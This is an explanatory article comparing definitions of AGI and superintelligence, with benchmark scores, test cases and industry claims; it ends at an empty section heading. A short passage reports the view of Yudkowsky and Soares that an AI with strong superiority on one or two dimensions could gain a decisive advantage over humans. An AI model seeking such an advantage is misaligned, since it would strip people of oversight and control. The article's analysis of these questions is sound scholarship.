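# Artificial intelligence, artificial superintelligence, and whether a superintelligence could find patterns that humans cannot

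## What artificial intelligence and artificial general intelligence mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the general name for machine systems that infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or content. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) usually means AI that far exceeds humans across virtually all of them. Many people expect an ASI to find patterns that no human could perceive and to predict events faster than any human could. How plausible that is depends partly on what the terms mean, and people use all three loosely.

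AI systems differ in breadth, meaning how many kinds of thing they can do, and in level, meaning how well they do them. Popular accounts mix up the two by placing narrow AI (which performs well on one task or one family of tasks), AGI and ASI on a single rising scale. Going from narrow AI to AGI takes more breadth, while going from AGI to ASI takes a higher level. A system can have one without the other, so some systems don't fit on the scale. Musser gives two examples in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a Scientific American article from September 2026. A pocket calculator is far better than any human at arithmetic but can do nothing else, and the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) were general even though they were barely articulate.

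AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, outperforms every human at that job and does nothing else. So when a machine finds a pattern that people had missed, that alone is not evidence that it is a superintelligence, or even an AGI.

AGI, the middle step, also has unclear boundaries. The essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023) lists three grades of AGI: a weak one at average human level, a partial one at expert level on most tasks, and a full one at or beyond expert level on roughly all intellectual tasks. It also calls the full grade "super-human", which many readers would take to mean ASI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now talk about AGI mean ASI.

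### What counts as AI

The term "artificial intelligence" comes from a 1955 proposal by John McCarthy and three colleagues for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They described the problem as making a machine behave in ways "that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". The proposal compares machines with people but doesn't specify how well a machine must perform. A program that plays mediocre checkers qualifies, because we would credit a mediocre human player with some intelligence too.

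Current official definitions no longer refer to human intelligence, and they still set no minimum level of capability. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, revised its definition in 2023. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that pursues explicit or implicit objectives and infers from its input how to generate outputs (predictions, content, recommendations or decisions) that can influence physical or virtual environments. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses nearly the same words. Both texts mention autonomy and the ability to adapt after release, but only as properties that vary from system to system. The only substantial restriction is that the system must infer, which excludes software that merely follows rules a programmer wrote by hand. The definitions therefore cover both a spam filter that learned from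 examples and the most capable AI system in the world.

A model, the core of a modern AI system, is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output using a huge number of adjustable values called weights. Training means adjusting those weights, usually with large amounts of data, until the outputs are good. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models.

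The term "AGI" exists because the term "AI" is so broad. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on why people still hesitate to call the newest models AGI, describes the term's origin. By about 2000, people were applying "AI" to chess programs, spam filters and the voice guides in shopping malls. Some researchers who wanted to return to the field's original ambition were planning a book in 2001 and needed a title. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Years later, the group learned that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in a little-noticed 1997 paper on military technology.

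### AGI as economically valuable work

OpenAI's definition of AGI has the most money behind it. Its 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system meets this definition if it works largely on its own and does better than people at most of the work that people pay for, whether or not it is conscious or thinks like a human.

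The charter doesn't specify whether "humans" means the average worker or the best specialist in each trade. Todd, in the early 2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?*, takes the sentence to mean that an employer would prefer the AI to a person for almost any job. This seems like the natural reading, and it is very demanding. It also makes the definition of AGI depend on the current economy, since the list of valuable jobs keeps changing.

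For several years the definition had legal force in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its main early investor. According to Huxiu's commentary *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), the October 2025 version let OpenAI declare that it had reached AGI, but an independent panel of experts had to confirm it. Confirmation would have ended Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue. It would also have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which was otherwise due to expire in 2030. In April 2026 the companies dropped the AGI condition. The revenue share now runs until 2030 and Microsoft's license to the models until 2032, regardless of any declaration of AGI. The same month, according to heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman published new company principles that give AGI less weight than the charter did.

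### AGI as a grid of breadth and level

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and other colleagues at Google DeepMind classify systems separately by breadth and performance. Breadth is either narrow or general, while performance has levels that compare the system with people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarize these levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). Level 0 is for systems with no AI, and the other levels are as follows.

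| Level | How well the system performs | Name of a general system at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | Emerging AGI |
| 2 | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Competent AGI |
| 3 | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Expert AGI |
| 4 | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Virtuoso AGI |
| 5 | Better than all humans | Artificial superintelligence |

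Every level in the narrow column has had examples for years. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the grid, which lists the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo at level 4, and AlphaFold and the chess engine Stockfish at level 5. In the general column, Morris and colleagues placed the chatbots of the time at level 1 and left the higher levels empty. According to Todd, they kept that assessment in a 2025 update.

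From level 2 of the grid upward, Morris and colleagues compare a system with skilled adults, which is a much harder test than comparing it with randomly chosen people. Most people know no tax law, so outperforming a random person at it is easy. The system must instead outperform the typical tax lawyer, as well as typical translators, planners and other skilled people across a wide range of non-physical tasks. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts, Morris and colleagues judge only what a system achieves, not how. They count physical skills as extra breadth that an AGI does not need.

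Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the grid has five grades of performance but treats breadth as yes-or-no. They propose five levels of breadth as well, so that a system that handles forty kinds of office task would not share a column with one that handles four thousand. The objection looks right, but the grid keeps its main benefit, since anyone who uses it still has to state breadth and performance separately.

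The levels are also hard to apply in practice because they are based on how a model ranks among people, whereas most benchmarks report the share of tasks it solved. Without human results on the same tasks, a score of 60% could be far above or far below the median professional's.

### AGI as a test score

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to measure AGI with a score. They define an AGI as a system that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They based the test on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides intelligence into broad abilities. Psychologists derived the theory from a century of statistical work on human ability tests, and it underlies most modern IQ tests. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten of these abilities, gave each 10% of the total score, and broke each into smaller tasks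 modelled on the ones psychologists give to people. A system that scores 100% counts as an AGI.

They published results for two OpenAI models in October 2025: GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025.

| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
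| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The models score zero on memory storage because training fixes their weights, and after release they learn nothing lasting from the people who use them. Developers work around this by including the relevant history in very long inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which a strong ability compensates for a missing one and makes the model look more general than it is. They think it fails on work that needs days or weeks of accumulated experience. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) examines the other lost points. GPT-5 scored 70.8% on a test of spatial reasoning, against a human average of 88.9%. When it had to answer obscure factual questions without the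 internet, it made something up more than 30% of the time.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which offers a framework for judging AGI claims, notes that one strength of the total score is that psychologists fixed the list of abilities in advance, so nobody can pass a system by picking the tests it does well on. The paper also notes that the definition doesn't require a system to transfer its abilities to new conditions, and leaves open whether the system may wait for a person to prompt it at every step.

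Then there is the averaging. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a plain average lets a brilliant result in mathematics pay for a total failure of memory. One can make the average less forgiving by replacing it with a power mean,

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

where the $x_i$ are the ten ability scores, each on a scale from 0 to 1. With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57%. With $p = 0.5$ it gets about 49%. As $p$ falls to zero the formula becomes the geometric mean, and GPT-5 gets nothing at all, because one of its ten scores is zero. Averaging across a range of such values, the paper arrives at about 24% for GPT-5. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of the point themselves. They warn that a system at 90% with no memory storage would be functionally impaired, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along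 with the total.

Both scored models are old by now, and nobody seems to have published a score for a newer one. The website that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for the framework still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. Newer models would surely do better, but it is hard to guess by how much, because a large gain on a well-known benchmark may add few points. For example, ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 98.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which was released on September 3, 2026. The closest item in the Hendrycks framework, inferring unstated rules from feedback, is worth one point out of 100, while memory storage is worth ten. Huxiu reports that Astra invents its own notation to cope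 with strange environments, but discards it afterwards and can't build on it in the next task.

In an essay with Hiscott, Khoja, a co-author of the framework, forecasts a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a note to a later reposting of the essay, he wrote that the latest models had made him more confident in this forecast.

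### Jagged ability

In the table of ten abilities, the system is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, which researchers call a jagged profile. Newer models have different strengths and weaknesses, but their profiles are still jagged.

GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which imitates ordinary office processes. 吴 (2026) reports both scores in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, an essay on what it would take for AGI to have really arrived. 吴's explanation is that the model excels where the rules are clear and someone can check the answer, but still often fails where the process is long and the goal is vague.

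The other example is a small store in San Francisco that, according to Huxiu, an AI ran on its own. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without thinking about the consequences, and lost $62,000 in its first four months. Many new shops with human owners also lose money, but an ordinary shopkeeper handles rent and leave correctly, so those mistakes are better evidence of the AI's limits than the loss is.

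Reliability is also uneven. According to the same commentary, Astra can work alone for about 12 hours if a 50% success rate is acceptable, but for only 70 minutes if it has to succeed 80% of the time.

Scores also depend on what is tested. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that the same Astra model scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning between requests. Both scores are genuine, but the lower one is closer to measuring the model by itself, and the higher one to measuring a complete system that someone has tuned for it. None of the three definitions specifies whether the model or the complete system has to qualify as an AGI, though the charter's use of the word "systems" suggests the complete system.

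### Whether humans are general

All three definitions use humans as the standard. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a mistake because humans aren't general. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, is a co-author. Evolution tuned us for a limited set of tasks that helped our ancestors survive. We are very good at those tasks and adapt quickly within their range. We are poor at tasks outside that range, but we hardly notice because we compare ourselves with one another.

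Goldfeder and colleagues give the example of Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player ever. They argue that he is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans are bad at it, because ordinary computer programs that are not hard to write beat him easily. They would replace AGI as a goal with what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence, meaning a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important they do and can also fill in the skills people lack. They would measure how quickly it learns a new task.

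Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universal intelligence would do well in every environment that a computer could simulate, and nobody thinks people can do that. A general intelligence could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data, and they think the human brain can. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so in practice they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

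That answer is true, but it applies equally to every physical machine, including the adaptable one they recommend, because each can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Counting those problems is also a strange way to measure how general a mind is, since most of them are arbitrary tables of inputs and outputs with nothing in them to learn.

The best defense of the AGI definitions is more modest than the one Hassabis and Musk gave. The definitions by Morris and colleagues and by Hendrycks and colleagues don't require humans to be general in any absolute sense. They can use human breadth as a convenient reference point, as mapmakers use sea level. The charge of inconsistency then applies to the word "general" but not to the tests. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this reply and insist that wording matters when it sets the goal of a whole field, which is a fair point about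 goals but not about the tests.

Part of their argument still holds, and it applies to hidden patterns. If people have blind spots that they can't perceive, a scale that stops at "as good as a well-educated adult" can't measure how well a machine does in those areas. A system could score 100% on the Hendrycks test without being any better than we are at noticing what we miss, and a system that is far better at this could score only 30%.

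### Who said in 2026 that AGI had arrived

The loudest claims about AGI came with the release of GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended a press briefing on September 3 by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves it to users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, presents the announcement alongside the charter's sentence about economically valuable work. Brockman instead linked the new era to Astra's ability to operate a computer as a person does, according to Forlini, and said that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he had once expected. Huxiu reports that when a journalist asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer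 affected the agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a spiritual concept.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, followed within days by declaring that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). In the same post he mentioned the more than 100,000 Nvidia processors that had trained Astra and the 400,000 still to come. It was his second such declaration of the year. He had based the first on the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. The AGI Society, a research association, found that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold for the September statements.

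Huxiu counts Musk as a third voice, but he only forecast that, by the end of 2027, AI should be able to do all work that doesn't involve physically changing the world.

Others who say that AGI is here do define it, but their definitions are less demanding. The consultancy Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* uses self-learning, collaboration and tool-building as its criteria. The stage now arriving on its four-stage scale, "competent" AGI, works within a specific domain and under close supervision. That is an odd thing to call general, and it is far from the "highly autonomous" systems in OpenAI's charter. Agüera y Arcas dates AGI to the first language models, as he and Peter Norvig had already argued in 2023. He told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", because a model that has mastered language will take on an open-ended set of tasks. This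 defines AGI by the range of tasks a model will attempt, regardless of how well it performs them. By that definition, he is probably right that AGI is several years old.

Most of those who disagree think AI must still reach a certain level or gain a particular ability. ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, called Astra an important advance in generality but said it was not claiming the model was AGI, 吴 reports. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another veteran of the field, thinks a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to read the entire internet first. Todd concluded in early 2026 that AI met none of the prominent definitions of AGI, but some of his evidence is out of date, since he wrote before GPT-6 and cited models' frequent failures at simple web navigation.

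Brockman's claim looks premature by the definition in OpenAI's own charter. A system that completes 41% of a test of routine office processes doesn't yet outperform people at most paid work, and the test doesn't cover manual jobs. The answer is less clear on the grid of Morris and colleagues. Astra's mathematics is well beyond level 2, and ARC Prize found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester to solve unfamiliar environments. But "competent AGI" requires matching the median skilled adult on most tasks, and no one has published the human comparisons needed to tell whether Astra does.

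## How researchers and companies define artificial superintelligence

Early definitions of ASI compared the machine with the single cleverest person. The most detailed recent definition, from Google DeepMind, compares it with tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years. A system could meet the early definitions and still fall far short of DeepMind's.

### Good and Bostrom

The idea of artificial superintelligence is older than the term. Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still.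 He called this an intelligence explosion.

Good infers the intelligence explosion from his definition, but some later writers have made it part of the definition. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, reserve "ultraintelligence" for AI that surpasses all humans and can also improve its own architecture. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, likewise makes the rate of self-improvement part of his scale. It seems better to keep the two separate, because whether a machine far more intelligent than humans would keep improving itself depends on things like how much computing power it gets and how hard the remaining problems are. A system that excelled at designing AI but was poor at everything else might also start an explosion, even though it wouldn't meet Good's definition.

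Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, did much to make "superintelligence" the usual word. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Those fields include social skills and wisdom as well as creative scientific work. A machine that excelled only at science and mathematics would therefore not qualify. Bostrom left open whether the intellect is conscious and what it runs on, such as one computer, a network of computers, or cultured brain tissue.

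His 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes three forms that such an intellect could take. *Superintelligence 5*, part of an online reading group on the book, summarizes them:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that work together.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals can't.

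In *Collective superintelligence*, Leo and Pablo write that a group qualifies as a collective superintelligence only if its members' joint performance vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains.

The form of a superintelligence would affect which hidden patterns it could find. A speed superintelligence would find only patterns that a person could find with enough time, which might be ten thousand years, while a quality superintelligence might find some that no person ever would. Bostrom thinks this difference would not last, because each form could eventually build the others.

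### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work on the dangers of advanced AI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. *Book Review*, a summary of the book, quotes their definition of ASI as AI that "exceeds every human at almost every mental task". It also quotes a phrase about AI smarter than humanity collectively, which is a much stricter standard.

*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares intelligence with engines. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have very little in common inside, but they all turn some other kind of energy into motion. Similarly, anything that does the work of intelligence counts as intelligent. The supplement divides this work into prediction, which is anticipating what one will observe, and steering, which is choosing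 actions that lead to a particular outcome. Within their narrow domains, the stock market predicts short-term share prices better than almost any individual, and the chess engine Stockfish steers games toward checkmate better than any human.

Prediction has an objective score, but the scoring rule needs some care. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 80%. If we pay her in proportion to the probability she gave to whatever happened, an honest forecast earns on average 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A claim of 100% earns 0.8, so this rule rewards exaggeration. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend the logarithm of that probability instead. The average score of a forecaster who states a probability $p$ is then

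$$0.8 \ln p + 0.2 \ln (1-p)$$

which is highest at $p = 0.8$. The honest forecast scores about −0.50, a forecast of 99% scores about −0.93, and a forecast of 100% scores minus infinity if the day turns out dry. Because there is one reality to predict, minds with the same information tend toward the same predictions as they get better. Steering has no such score. Two equally skilled generals can be fighting for opposite outcomes.

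Researchers can in principle measure prediction, one of the two abilities that Yudkowsky and Soares mean by intelligence, without asking whether a machine thinks like a person. If a machine has found a real pattern that people miss, it should predict the events that the pattern affects better than they do.

*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a book review in Reason, objects that this account merges understanding with acting. If intelligence includes steering, it argues, any sufficiently intelligent system is by definition an agent that reshapes the world, so the book's premise already contains its alarming conclusion. The review gives the example of Google Maps, which predicts travel times but can't drive your car.

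Yudkowsky and Soares answer that very good prediction requires steering. To predict the physical world, a mind sometimes has to design an experiment, run it, and change the plan halfway through when it realizes it needs stronger magnets. Even choosing what to think about next requires some strategy. I don't think the charge of circularity succeeds, because this is a claim about how prediction works. But planning an experiment is still far from trying to control the world.

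The dispute matters less to the definition of ASI than it may seem, because a system that outperforms every human at almost every mental task must also outperform them at planning. A system that only found patterns and made predictions, however well, would not qualify as ASI.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a system could be dangerous before it meets their definition. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they write that strong superiority on one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage over humans.

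### The 2025 statement and the companies

On October 22, 2025, a group of scientists and public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which sets out the call, has since gathered more than 71,000 signatures. It asks for a ban until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for proceeding.

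A note above the statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The statement itself doesn't define the term. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses a looser definition, in which the AI outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. Under a ban, this difference could determine which systems are legal. For example, an AI that beat everyone at only 60% of cognitive tasks would meet the looser definition but not the stricter one.

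In April 2026, OpenAI defined superintelligence in a paper of policy proposals, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). According to the technology news site The Decoder, the company means AI that can outperform the smartest humans even when they have AI to help them. Goldman's Fortune article, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), describes the same idea but doesn't mention humans having help from AI.

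Letting the humans use AI changes the standard a great deal, and this part of the definition is hard to interpret. If the humans may use the system under test, they can hand in its answers, and it will almost never outperform them. If they may use only weaker systems, the result depends on how much weaker those are. The definition is most useful if it is read to mean that the humans can use the best other AI systems available at the time.

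Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in July 2025 that Meta defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way. In a public letter the same day, he described "personal superintelligence", which would help each user pursue their own goals. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, announced that Microsoft was pursuing "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that always serves people. The words "personal" and "humanist" describe the AI's purpose rather than its level of ability. Suleyman also said that such systems would tend to specialize in domains such as medicine, although by most of the definitions in this section, a system that is superhuman only in medicine is narrow AI.

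### Google DeepMind's definition

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives the most concrete definition. Fourteen researchers did the work at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI. The paper defines an AGI as a system that roughly matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. An ASI is superhuman across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest, and it must outperform large groups of experts, whereas the top level of the grid by Morris and colleagues only requires a system to outperform individuals.

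Genewein and colleagues compare ASI with groups of people because it is hard to say what counts as one AI. A developer can run millions of instances of the same model at once, and they would count all of them as a single ASI. If the rival were one person, every test would first have to settle whether a thousand cooperating copies are one competitor or a thousand. They set the bar high enough to avoid that question. The human side can also recruit from the entire human population and use either its best individual or a group of whatever size works best.

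They then give rough numbers for this standard. An ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and knowledge available in 2010, and it should do so in a tenth of the time or less. A group of this size is comparable to a specialized research field or a large corporation. If it has 20,000 members, they put in 200,000 years of expert work, and the ASI has to do better within about a year.

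Genewein and colleagues use the numbers only to give a sense of scale. They think of intelligence as a continuum that ends in a theoretical ideal called Universal AI, so they want ASI to be a clear step above AGI but see no need for an exact threshold. The summary at the end of their paper refers to a smaller group, "thousands" of experts, and says "years" instead of ten years.

They also accept that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks, but never above it, would arguably be a form of superintelligence, between their AGI and their ASI. The essay *Keep the Future Human* calls roughly this kind of system full AGI, and points out that no human has such a range. Like DeepMind's definition of superintelligence, the essay's requires AI to outperform collective human expertise, but it allows the advantage to be in generality, quality, speed or something else. Genewein and colleagues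 require the ASI to be both better and faster.

They also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of humans helping it. This has some appeal because it doesn't require choosing a group size or year. In chess, for example, a strong player working with an engine could once beat the engine alone, but today the player adds almost nothing.

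Genewein and colleagues rejected this definition for two reasons. First, the bar could be far too high. People might keep contributing a little to systems that are already much more capable than any human organization, and none of those systems would count as ASI while they did. Second, the definition wrongly suggests that people would be obsolete once they could no longer add any cognitive work. They would still be needed to get results from the ASI that people find useful and worthwhile. The first reason is stronger, since a better name would fix much of the second problem.

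### Four questions that separate the definitions

The definitions differ in how many tasks they cover, whom the machine must outperform and by how much, and how much time and money it may use.

| Definition | How many tasks | By what margin | Compared with whom | Time and money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | All intellectual activities | Far | Any one person | Not stated |
| Bostrom (1998) | Practically every field | Much | The best human brains | Not stated |
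| Yudkowsky and Soares | Almost every mental task | Any | Every human | Not stated |
| Note to the 2025 statement | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Significantly | All humans | Not stated |
| OpenAI (2026) | Not stated | Any | The smartest humans, with AI to help them | Not stated |
| Genewein and colleagues | Virtually all tasks and domains | Reliably better | Tens of thousands of experts with ten years and 2010 technology | A tenth of the time or less; money not stated |

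No machine can satisfy Good's "all" if it is taken literally. Many adults already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so no machine can far surpass them at it. The later qualifiers "practically", "almost" and "virtually" are therefore reasonable, but nobody has said which tasks the machine may fail or how to count tasks, such as whether bookkeeping is one task or five hundred.

The phrase "all humans" in the note to the 2025 statement is also ambiguous. It could mean each human separately or all humans working together, and the second reading is a stricter standard than DeepMind's.

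No row in the table includes cost, although it can matter as much as time. Suppose a system beats the 20,000 experts but each attempt costs $1 billion. At $200,000 a year each, the experts would have cost $40 billion over ten years, so the system would be cheaper for a problem of that size but too expensive for everyday work. The high cost may be temporary. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a $1 billion workload would cost about $250,000 after six years and just under $1,000 after ten.

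### Five test cases

The table below applies each definition to five cases. The authors have judged only a few of these cases, so most entries come from reading the definitions literally. The entries in the last row, for a corporation, are based on performance alone and ignore the fact that a corporation isn't a machine.

| Case | Good | Bostrom (1998) | Yudkowsky and Soares | 2025 note | OpenAI | Genewein and colleagues |
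|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | No | No | No | No | Unclear | No |
| AlphaFold | No | No | No | No | Unclear | No |
| A million copies of a median worker | No | No | Probably not | Probably not | Unclear | Probably not |
| Today's best public models | No | No | No | No | Unclear | No |
| A large corporation | No | No | Unclear | Unclear | Probably | No |

The chess engine and AlphaFold don't qualify under definitions that require breadth. Genewein and colleagues explicitly exclude AlphaFold and the Go program AlphaGo. OpenAI's definition is the exception because it doesn't specify a range of tasks. Taken literally, it includes the newest chess engine, which would beat a grandmaster assisted by an older engine. OpenAI surely doesn't mean that, but the definition needs a phrase like "at nearly everything" to rule it out.

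A million copies of a program as capable as a median office worker could do an enormous amount of work that splits into independent pieces, but much intellectual work doesn't split that way. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact online. One person working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times faster, but ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one. Some problems also need deeper thinking, which adding more workers may not provide. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* gives the example that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, though Einstein succeeded.

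Good's and Bostrom's definitions therefore exclude the million workers, since the best individuals would still beat them at the hardest tasks. Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence also excludes them, because it requires a system to be vastly better than the largest companies, which already employ more than a million people. Genewein and colleagues would count the copies as one system, but it would still have to beat experts at virtually everything.

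This verdict might not last if the copies can learn. One copy could study tax law for several years, and the developer could then duplicate it 10,000 times. Before long, the million copies might include competent specialists in every trade, which would bring them close to the in-between category that Genewein and colleagues describe, and well beyond what "median worker" suggests.

Today's best public models are general, unlike AlphaFold, but they fail because their abilities are too uneven. GPT-6 Astra's 41% on routine office processes excludes it under any definition that requires an AI to do well at almost all tasks. In mathematics, though, frontier AI may already be near DeepMind's bar on single problems. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-built proof that solutions of a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can blow up in finite time. They also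 mention a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on quantum speed-ups. Specialists had worked on both problems for more than ten years, although never tens of thousands of them at once. OpenAI's entry is "unclear" because its definition doesn't specify whether outperforming humans at mathematics is enough.

The corporation is the hardest case. Bostrom excluded companies in 1998 because they aren't intellects and because they do worse than a human brain in many fields. For example, he said that nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". But a company can hold a conversation through a spokesperson. More generally, it can give any task to its best employee, so it need never do much worse than that person, and it does far better on work it can divide up. A company that employed the best person in every field might well exceed every human at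 almost every mental task, which is why the entry for Yudkowsky and Soares is "unclear".

Real companies fall short of this partly because they are slow. As AISafety.info points out, no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute, or play great chess at one second per move. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of the retailer Target, which reacts to someone stealing chewing gum no faster than the employee standing there. Any cleverness the organization adds went into its procedures months or years earlier.

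DeepMind's definition mostly avoids the question of whether corporations count as superintelligences, because an ASI has to outperform roughly a large corporation. This is an advantage. If corporations counted, superintelligence would have existed for a long time, and the word would no longer describe anything new.

### Whether the bar moves

Any standard for superintelligence set relative to humans seems to rise as humans get better tools. A clever person today has a laptop and several AI models, rather than the slide rule and library they would have had in 1965. In the extreme case, which Genewein and colleagues themselves point out, humans could match an ASI at any task by first building an ASI and giving it the task, so no system could ever qualify.

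They reply by limiting the human side to 2010 technology and ten years, which they say is not enough to build an ASI first. History supports this claim. From 2010 to 2020, far more than tens of thousands of people worldwide worked on computing, and by the end they had language models that were well short of AGI. The reply therefore answers the objection, because better tools in 2026 or 2040 don't raise a standard based on 2010 technology.

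A fixed bar becomes less informative over time, however. By 2040, a system might outperform the research field of 2010 and still count as an ASI, even if an ordinary company with 2040 tools could outperform it. Bostrom's book also uses a fixed bar, tying the threshold for collective superintelligence to human performance in the early twenty-first century. OpenAI's definition instead compares a system with humans who use AI, so the bar can rise with every new model. The fixed bar is better for measuring how powerful a system is, while the moving one is better for judging whether people can still keep up with it.

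DeepMind's bar is also impossible to test directly, because nobody can assemble tens of thousands of experts, take away everything invented since 2010, and wait ten years. The nearest substitute is a problem that a whole field has long tried and failed to solve, and such problems are much more common in mathematics than in management or diplomacy. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to measure general intelligence above the human level with a finite set of tests. Showing that a system has passed their bar is therefore much harder than showing that it falls short, since a few ordinary failures are enough to show the latter.

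## How governments and lawmakers use the word superintelligence

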